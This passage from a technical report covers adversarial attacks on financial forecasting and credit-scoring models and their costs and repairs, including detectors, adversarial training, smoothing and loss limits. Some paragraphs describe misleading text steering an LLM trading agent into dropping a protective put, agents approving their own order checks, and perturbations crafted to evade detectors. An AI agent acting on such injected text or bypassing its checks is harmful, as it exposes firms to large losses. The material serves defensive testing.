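Market data are not separated. If even good models predict only about 60% of daily price moves correctly, very similar histories probably often lead to opposite outcomes. Credit data are not separated either, since some borrowers default while others with almost identical applications repay. The guarantee of Yang and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to market or credit data.

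Overlapping classes limit how robust any model can be. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on given data. Requiring the same answer throughout a neighbourhood of each input makes the classes overlap more and raises this minimum. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a proof shows that no change within the neighbourhood makes the answer wrong. Zhang and Sun calculated that no classifier can exceed 67.49% on this measure for CIFAR-10. The best method they cite, from 2023, reached 62.84%.

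The best achievable robust accuracy can be lower than the best achievable accuracy without forcing a choice between the two. Suppose a stock rises on 60% of days when a signal is positive and falls on 60% of days when it is negative. A model that follows the signal is right 60% of the time. If a permitted change can reverse the signal on 10% of days, the model's robust accuracy is 0.9 × 60% = 54%. Moving the decision threshold a little would improve neither figure, so the most accurate rule based on this signal is also the most robust, unless the signal can be reversed on so many days that a constant forecast does better.

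Accuracy and robustness conflict when the extra accuracy comes from inputs that an attacker can reverse, as could happen in an order-book model that relies on the balance of buy and sell orders. Suppose a signal that is hard to manipulate is right on 52% of days, and adding many weak signals raises historical accuracy to 55%. Under the limit derived by Tsipras and colleagues, robust accuracy is then at most 0.52 / 0.48 × 45% = 48.75%, which is worse than a coin toss. The conflict is still much milder than in their original example, because each extra point of historical accuracy lowers the limit by about 1.08 points instead of 19.

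Noisy outcomes can also make a model fragile through overfitting. A price may fall after a history that usually precedes a rise. A network large enough to fit every outcome in its training data will learn these exceptions and may make wrong forecasts for histories close to them. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that, given enough training examples, any classifier that fits randomly mislabelled data perfectly can be fooled on at least a quarter of inputs. Such a classifier may still be accurate on new, unaltered data.

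The theorem requires about 850,000 examples for three inputs and about 21 trillion for ten if 10% of labels are wrong, the inputs can take any value in their range, and the budget is a tenth of that range. Experiments that Paleka and Sanyal cite found the same effect with only 50,000 images, so the theorem does not fully explain it. A developer can look for this problem before running any attack by comparing accuracy on training and test data. A price model that is right on 100% of training days but only 55% of test days has memorised the exceptions.

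### Evidence from credit and forecasting models

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested three models on nearly 400,000 loans from the online lender Lending Club. Their gradient-based attacks changed only numbers an applicant might influence, such as income and card balances. They scored the models mainly by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen good loan above a randomly chosen bad one. The table also gives the share of actual defaults each model predicted.

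| Model | AUC, unaltered | AUC, single-step attack | AUC, DeepFool | Defaults caught, unaltered | Defaults caught, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 75.8% | 56.2% |
| Neural network | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Transformer | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 75.9% | 50.5% |

The transformer had the best AUC on unaltered data, by a tiny margin, but missed about half of the defaults under DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest input change that reverses a decision. The neural network had the lowest AUC on unaltered data and resisted both attacks best. It did worst when random extreme values replaced some inputs instead, so the robustness ranking depended on the test.

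DeepFool has no fixed limit on how much it changes an input, so the changes may have differed in size across the three models. The single-step attack could move each number by a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million, so unless the researchers removed the largest ones, this would let an applicant overstate income by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Niewzwaag and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of unaltered and attacked applications. This barely changed the transformer's AUC on unaltered data, which was 0.903. But its AUC under the single-step attack was 0.979, which is suspicious because a worst-case attack should not improve a model's score. The attack appears to have altered only the applications of borrowers who defaulted, so the model could learn to treat the alteration itself as a sign of default.

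Training on attacked data can improve a model's accuracy on unaltered data. Anand and Pappas found that it lowered their forecaster's error on three of four datasets, including from 10.62 to 7.35 for river flow, and raised it slightly for road traffic. They attribute an improvement on electricity data to less overfitting, though the extra training alone may explain some of it. Tsipras and colleagues found that it also helped image models trained on few examples, but that it reduced accuracy once the training set was large enough. Financial records are often short, so a price model might benefit too.

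Some choices that improve a historical score seem to increase fragility. When Zhang and colleagues gave forecasting models 512 past values instead of 128, accuracy on unaltered data improved, but the error under a gradient attack grew more than sevenfold. Part of that increase is probably because the attack could alter half of the values in each case, and so changed four times as many in the longer history. Larger models also tended to be more vulnerable to gradient attacks, with one exception, but size had no consistent effect when the attacker could not use gradients.

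### A selection rule that uses both scores

Since neither score reliably predicts the other, a developer should measure both before choosing a model:

1. Score every model on the same out-of-sample inputs, first unaltered and then under the most harmful changes that a realistic outsider could make.
2. Reject any model that does no better than a constant forecast on unaltered inputs, or that hardly responds when another day's input replaces the real one.
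3. If the historical accuracies of two remaining models differ by less than two standard errors, choose the one with the higher robust accuracy.
4. If the difference is larger, estimate q, the share of decisions that altered inputs will affect, and choose the model with the higher expected accuracy.

Expected accuracy = (1 − q) × historical accuracy + q × robust accuracy

The following figures are invented. Three models forecast a stock's direction on 2,000 test days, and the stock rises on 52% of them.

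| Model (invented figures) | Historical accuracy | Robust accuracy | Forecasts changed by another day's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 56.0% | 20% | 49% |
| F | 55.2% | 46% | 48% |
| G | 52.0% | 51% | 2% |

Model G has the highest robust accuracy, but it fails step 2 because it forecasts a rise almost every day and does no better than a constant forecast.

Suppose models E and F disagree on 400 of 2,000 days, with E right on 208 of them and F on 192. E's lead is 16 days, or 0.8 percentage points. If each model were equally likely to be right when they disagree, the standard error of the lead would be √400 / 2,000, or 1 point. The lead could easily be luck, so step 3 selects F.

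Even if E's lead were genuine, F would have the higher expected accuracy whenever q exceeded 0.8 / (0.8 + 26), or about 3%, which is roughly one trading day in 33. If altered inputs affected more than about 35% of decisions, F's expected accuracy would fall below 52%, and the developer would do better to forecast a rise every day than to use any of the three models.

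## Costing a failure and repairing the model

Expected accuracy treats all wrong forecasts alike, but some cost far more than others. The cost depends on the size of the position, how far the price moves before someone corrects the error, and the expense of closing the position:

Loss = position × (adverse price move + exit cost)

Suppose altered data make a model short $10 million of a stock. The price rises 3% before the firm notices, and buying the shares back costs another 1%, so the firm loses $400,000. An exit cost of 1% is plausible for a thinly traded stock. If the stock has a daily volatility of 4% and a daily volume of $40 million, then under the square-root law given earlier, with a constant of about 0.5, buying $10 million moves the price by about 4% × 0.5 × √(10 / 40) = 1%.

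Errors that last longer tend to cost more. If daily returns are independent, the typical price move doubles when the error lasts four times as long. The price can also move in favour of the wrong position, so the tester should record both the average and the worst loss over paired runs with different starting dates.

The size of an options order can be a poor guide to its possible loss. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes selling a put at $100 and buying another at $95 for protection, which collects $1 per share overall and can lose at most $400. If misleading text leads a trading agent to leave out the protective put, the maximum loss rises to $9,900. The agent is still betting that the stock won't fall, so a test that counts reversed decisions would miss the failure.

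### The break-even frequency

Suppose a strategy earns $10,000 on a normal day and loses $400,000 on a day when manipulation succeeds. If q is the share of such days:

Average daily profit = (1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $400,000

The backtest's average of $10,000 a day is correct only if q is zero. The true average is $9,590 a day if q is 0.1% and $5,900 if it is 1%. The average falls to zero when q = 10,000 / 410,000, or about 2.4%, which is roughly six days in a trading year. At 5%, the strategy loses an average of $10,500 a day.

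Official records don't show q, because most manipulation never reaches a court. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, studied traders who buy or sell aggressively at the end of the day to move the closing price. They used prosecuted cases from four US and Canadian exchanges and a statistical model that jointly estimates the probability that manipulation occurs and the probability that the authorities detect and prosecute it. They estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices, and that for each case prosecuted, 308 to 326 others escape detection or prosecution.

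These estimates imply that about one closing price in 30,000 leads to a prosecution. A firm that used prosecutions to estimate how often manipulation occurs would conclude that its break-even frequency was more than 700 times the actual rate. With the 1% estimate, the break-even frequency is only 2.4 times the rate of manipulation.

The 1% estimate also differs from the firm's q because it leaves out false news, spoofing and corrupted data feeds, and includes manipulation that would not change the model's decision. It is also an average. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found more manipulation at month and quarter ends, and in stocks with medium to low liquidity. A strategy that trades mainly in those conditions could face a much higher rate.

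The rate can also change as the strategy grows. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) models an attacker who weighs the gain from each attack against its cost. Such an attacker might ignore a $1 million strategy and attack the same strategy once it manages $100 million.

A firm's own trading history can show that manipulation is rare only if the firm would recognise every manipulated day. If 2.4% of days were manipulated, such a firm would have about a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 122 days, so half a year without one would be reassuring. The owner of the headline-trading system described at the start of this report probably would not have recognised every case. It is safer to report the break-even frequency and the average profit at several values of q than to rely on one estimate.

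### What an attack costs a lender

Lenders usually estimate future losses on a loan with this formula:

Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure is the amount owed at default, and loss given default is the share of it the lender does not recover. A $10,000 loan with a 5% probability of default and a 60% loss given default has an expected loss of $300.

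Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, used this formula to estimate the cost of an attack. Baviskar trained a neural network with two hidden layers on a credit default dataset, then ran two attacks on it with full knowledge of its weights. The attacks could change each input by up to 0.05 on a standardised scale, where one unit is normally one standard deviation. One attack took a single gradient step, and the other took ten smaller steps.

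| Measure | No attack | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.7350 | 0.6584 | 0.6575 |
| Accuracy | 81.3% | 75.6% | 74.3% |
| Calibration error | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.081 |
| Expected loss | 15,071 | 15,833 | 15,841 |
| Value at risk (95%) | 37,376 | 37,912 | 38,141 |

AUC is again the chance that the model ranks a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates. Value at risk is the loss that the portfolio has a 5% chance of exceeding. The last two rows are in notional units of money.

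The fall in AUC is too large for sampling error to explain, because the confidence intervals with and without the ten-step attack do not overlap. The 5% rise in expected loss is harder to interpret. The attack does not change who defaults, so if exposures and recovery rates also stayed the same, the rise means only that the model predicted more defaults. Real applicants, however, want to look safer. If they all succeeded, expected loss on this measure would fall while the lender's actual losses rose.

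Baviskar does not name the dataset, so other researchers can't repeat the test or judge whether the altered applications were realistic. The plausibility rules mostly check one field at a time. Baviskar also reports no result for random changes of the same size.

A better estimate counts the future defaulters that the model approves only because of the attack. In tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues, logistic regression caught 75.8% of defaults on unaltered applications and 65.0% under the single-step attack. If 1,000 future defaulters altered their applications this way, the lender would approve another 108 of them. With the dataset's average loan of $14,000 and an assumed loss given default of 60%, this would cost about $900,000. If only one in 20 altered their applications, the cost would be about $45,000. If an attack also makes the model reject good borrowers, the lost interest adds to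 the cost.

### Choosing a repair

A firm can keep altered data away from the model, make the model less sensitive to them, or limit the damage when it fails.

| Repair | How it reduces the cost | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Second data source | Blocks data that disagree with another supplier | Subscriptions, and false alarms when feeds are out of step |
| Detector | Blocks inputs that look altered | False alarms, delay and regular retraining |
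| Separate models for separate inputs | Limits how far one altered input can move the decision | Patterns that span several inputs |
| Training on perturbed data | Makes the model less sensitive to similar changes | Computing time and sometimes accuracy |
| Certified bounds | Prove that small changes cannot reverse certain decisions | Many model runs per forecast and sometimes accuracy |
| Limits outside the model | Reduce the loss from a wrong decision | Some profitable trades |

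### Checking the inputs

The simplest protection against a corrupted price feed is to compare it with another one. Nehemya and colleagues suggest collecting prices from several brokers and discarding any that do not match. They note that this may be expensive for an individual trader, and that feeds that nobody has tampered with can also disagree because of errors or delays.

Their changes are only about 0.02% of the price, so timing matters a great deal. For a stock with a daily volatility of 1.5%, two unaltered feeds one second apart would differ by more than 0.02% about 4% of the time, and feeds ten seconds apart would do so about half the time. The firm therefore has to match prices by when the trades happened, not by when the prices arrive.

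A second market data feed does not help against spoofing, because both feeds will show the same misleading orders. To check news, the firm would need a second source that does not repeat the first. A lender can check a stated income against payslips or tax records. Trading agents often lack such checks. Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems for trading options and found that none compared market data from different sources or verified where its text came from.

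A detector needs no second source. Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors on the exact perturbation the attacker would use, which gave them an unrealistic advantage. One compared each input with the most similar training examples and failed to find the altered data. The other, a neural network, found more but raised many false alarms. Both got worse over the following weeks. Their training set was the data used to compute the perturbation, with the perturbation added to 10% of it. If this was the set of 120 samples described earlier, only about 12 were altered, so a larger set might have given better results.

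A detector with many false alarms can still be worth using. Suppose one catches 90% of manipulated days and wrongly flags 5% of normal days, and the strategy, which earns $10,000 on a normal day, doesn't trade on flagged days. False alarms cost an average of $500 per normal day, while each correct alarm saves $400,000. The detector pays for itself if manipulation affects more than about 0.14% of days. If it affects 1% of days, about 85% of the alarms will be false, but the detector will still raise the average daily profit from $5,900 to about $9,000.

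The calculation changes if attackers learn to avoid the alarm. Anand and Pappas searched for changes to a customer's electricity data that would mislead a forecaster without triggering a detector. They tested two detectors, each with a forecaster trained to resist such attacks. The first detector gave four or five false alarms a month, and undetected attacks raised the average error from 46 to 225. The second gave two or three false alarms a year, and undetected attacks raised the error only to 108. Anand and Pappas favour the first because it allowed less error per unit of perturbation, but an owner who pays for the total error would prefer the second.

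### Separate models for separate inputs

If one model uses prices and another uses news, a false headline can affect only part of the final score. Suppose each model gives a score from −1 to 1, and the system weights prices at 0.7 and news at 0.3. With a price score of 0.8, even a news score of −1 leaves the total at 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.26, so the system still buys. With equal weights, the total would be −0.1 and the system would sell.

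*Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a similar guarantee for systems that combine the outputs of separate models. The smallest change that can reverse the decision depends on each model's weight and confidence. The protection is weaker if one event can alter both inputs or if both models use the same faulty code. In Ma's gold-price tests, combining two networks helped little when the attack could change both images or when the networks were very fragile.

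A single model can also learn to depend less on any one input. *CoLAS* (2026) describes a trading model whose training removes one type of input at a time, or adds noise to it, and penalises the model if its forecast changes. This prepares the model for missing or noisy data, but random corruption may not protect it against carefully chosen changes. Both designs make the model slower to act on genuine news that the other inputs don't yet reflect.

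### Training on perturbed data

Adversarial training aims to remove the weakness. Nehemya and colleagues added their fixed perturbation to some of the training data, kept the original labels and retrained the network. When 40% of the retraining data contained the perturbation, the attack's success rate fell from more than 90% to around 70%, but accuracy on unaltered data also fell, from just under 70% to just under 60%.

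The success rate was already about 50% without an attack. If that baseline did not change, retraining removed about half of the attack's effect but also about half of the network's advantage over a coin toss. Nehemya and colleagues concluded that the retraining method is unsuitable for trading.

Baviskar reached a more favourable conclusion for credit scoring. Adversarial training raised the AUC on unaltered data from 0.735 to 0.743, and the AUC under the ten-step attack from 0.658 to 0.666. Because both rose by 0.008, the attack still lowered the AUC by about 0.077. Training made the model slightly better at ranking borrowers without making that ranking less sensitive to attack. It also cut the calibration error under attack from 0.081 to about 0.03.

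Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict over accuracy:

- **The perturbation.** Nehemya and colleagues used one fixed pattern that pushed every forecast towards a rise. If it resembled genuine upward momentum, a network that learned to ignore it would also lose a useful signal. Baviskar computed new changes at each training step, and these could push a prediction either way.
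- **Its size.** A price change of 0.02% is about a quarter of a standard deviation of one-minute returns for the stock in the earlier example. Baviskar's limit was a twentieth of a standard deviation, though the two scales are not strictly comparable.
- **Overfitting.** Baviskar's model may have gained from reduced overfitting, as Anand and Pappas suggested for their forecaster. With nearly 400,000 loans, Niewzwaag and colleagues had less overfitting to correct, and the AUC of their transformer fell slightly, from 0.905 to between 0.901 and 0.904.
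- **The measure.** AUC depends only on how the model ranks borrowers. If retraining lowers every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same, but accuracy can fall until the developer adjusts the cut-off.

Neither study tests these explanations. Baviskar also gives no confidence interval, so the gain of 0.008 could be due to chance. A developer could learn more by training the same model separately on fixed changes and on newly computed changes of the same size, repeating each run several times, and reporting both accuracy and AUC.

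Adversarial training may also protect only against the kind of change used in training. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that training on gradient attacks did not help when random extreme values replaced some inputs. In that test, the transformer's AUC was 0.864 with ordinary training, 0.858 after training on single-step attacks, and 0.875 after training on a mixture of attacks.

### Certified bounds

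Attacks give only an upper estimate of robust accuracy, but a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no change below a certain size can reverse a decision. The guarantee based on a known Lipschitz constant is one example. Randomised smoothing provides a certificate for models whose constant is too hard to compute:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
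2. Run the model on every copy and use the majority decision.
3. Count the share of copies that agree with the majority, and lower it to allow for sampling error. Call the result p.
4. Calculate the certified radius:

Radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A change to the input cannot reverse the majority decision if its length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value) is below this radius. A small change shifts the distribution of the noisy copies only slightly, so it still overlaps heavily with the original distribution and the vote cannot change much.

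Suppose σ is 0.1 and the model predicts a rise for 900 of 1,000 noisy copies. With 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least about 87%, which gives a radius of about 0.11. A change spread equally over 100 inputs could move each one by 0.011 without reversing the decision. With 6,000 inputs, the figure falls to about 0.0014. More noise can increase the radius, but it also obscures useful detail in the inputs. The guarantee covers only the majority decision, so the firm has to trade on that decision rather than the model's original forecast.

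*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) adapted smoothing to detectors of unusual patterns in time series and measured changes with dynamic time warping, which treats two series as similar if one is a slightly delayed or stretched version of the other. Each decision required 1,000 model runs, which may be too slow for a high-frequency trader.

Their results on credit-card data show why a certificate should come with an accuracy score. One detector had a certified radius above zero on 99.86% of inputs, but it had become useless. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, had fallen from 0.192 to 0.003. On the same data, smoothing raised another detector's F1 score from 0.422 to 0.450, with 51.75% of inputs certified. A firm should therefore report the share of decisions that are both correct and certified.

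### Limits outside the model

A fixed limit can reduce losses even if nobody notices the manipulation. Its effect on the break-even frequency depends on the type of limit. Halving every position roughly halves both the $10,000 daily profit and the $400,000 loss, so the break-even frequency stays near 2.4%, but the smaller loss makes the firm more likely to survive a bad day.

A loss limit can raise the break-even frequency. Suppose the firm closes the $10 million position once the price has moved 1% against it. The loss is then $100,000 plus the $100,000 exit cost. If the limit also closes some good trades early, costing the firm $1,000 on a normal day, the break-even frequency is 9,000 / 209,000, or 4.3%. This estimate assumes the price does not jump past the limit before the firm can trade. If many firms use the same limit, their trades can push the price further against them, as automatic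 selling did in the simulated stock market described earlier.

Options systems need a limit on the maximum loss of the whole position, because a limit on the number of contracts would not catch a missing protective put. Wang and Saxena examined 26 options systems, 22 of which could place orders. Ten of these 22 enforced some limit outside the language model before trading, but only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss. Thirteen of the 26 could take positions with unlimited losses, including six of the eight that brokers provide. These figures describe the systems' documented controls, not the results of attacks.

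The model must also not be able to approve its own exceptions. In one broker's system, an agent must request a trial run before each order and then submit the code it receives. Since the same agent takes both steps, the check confirms that the two requests match, but no one independent has approved the trade.

### Retesting after a repair

A perturbation computed on the old model may fail on the repaired one simply because the weights have changed. Attackers can search for a new perturbation on the repaired model, so the tester must do the same. Nehemya and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of repairs assume an attacker who cannot adapt.

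The new search should cover the whole repaired system. After adversarial training, the tester recalculates the gradients on the new weights and also tries types of changes that the training left out. For a detector, the tester keeps only changes that don't trigger the alarm, as Anand and Pappas did. For a smoothed model, the tester averages the gradient over many noisy copies, because the gradient from a single copy may be misleading. For a loss limit, the tester looks for the sequence of trades that loses the most money while staying within the limit, such as many small losses in different stocks.

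The search should also account for how much each decision is worth. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* warns that a defence that treats all cases as equally important can make a model less robust against attackers who value some cases more. A lender might protect most of its $2,000 loans while its $40,000 loans become easier to obtain by fraud. Measuring the loss in dollars would reveal this problem even if average robust accuracy hid it.

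The tester should also repeat the backtest and the random-noise baseline on data that was not used in the repair. Otherwise, a repair could look successful even though it damages ordinary performance or happens to suit only one test period.

### A short report form

The form should begin with the model version, the test period, who could make the changes and how, what counts as a wrong answer, and which searches the tester ran. The results can then fit in one table. In this invented example, the firm has retrained a price model and added a loss limit. The percentages in the column headings are the largest price changes allowed, and the losses are for changes of up to 0.02%.

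| Model and attack | Historical accuracy | Accuracy with random changes, 0.02% | Robust accuracy, 0.01% | Robust accuracy, 0.02% | Robust accuracy, 0.05% | Profit on a normal day | Loss on a manipulated day | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.2% | 54.9% | 46% | 31% | 8% | $10,000 | $400,000 | 2.4% |
| Repaired model, old attack | 54.6% | 54.5% | 53% | 50% | 41% | $8,800 | $120,000 | 6.8% |
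| Repaired model, adapted attack | 54.6% | 54.5% | 50% | 42% | 19% | $8,800 | $200,000 | 4.2% |

The firm should base its decision on the last row. The repair costs $1,200 on a normal day and saves $200,000 on a manipulated one, so it is worth making if manipulation succeeds on more than about 0.6% of days. Using the old attack would have put this threshold at about 0.4% and made the repair look better than it is.
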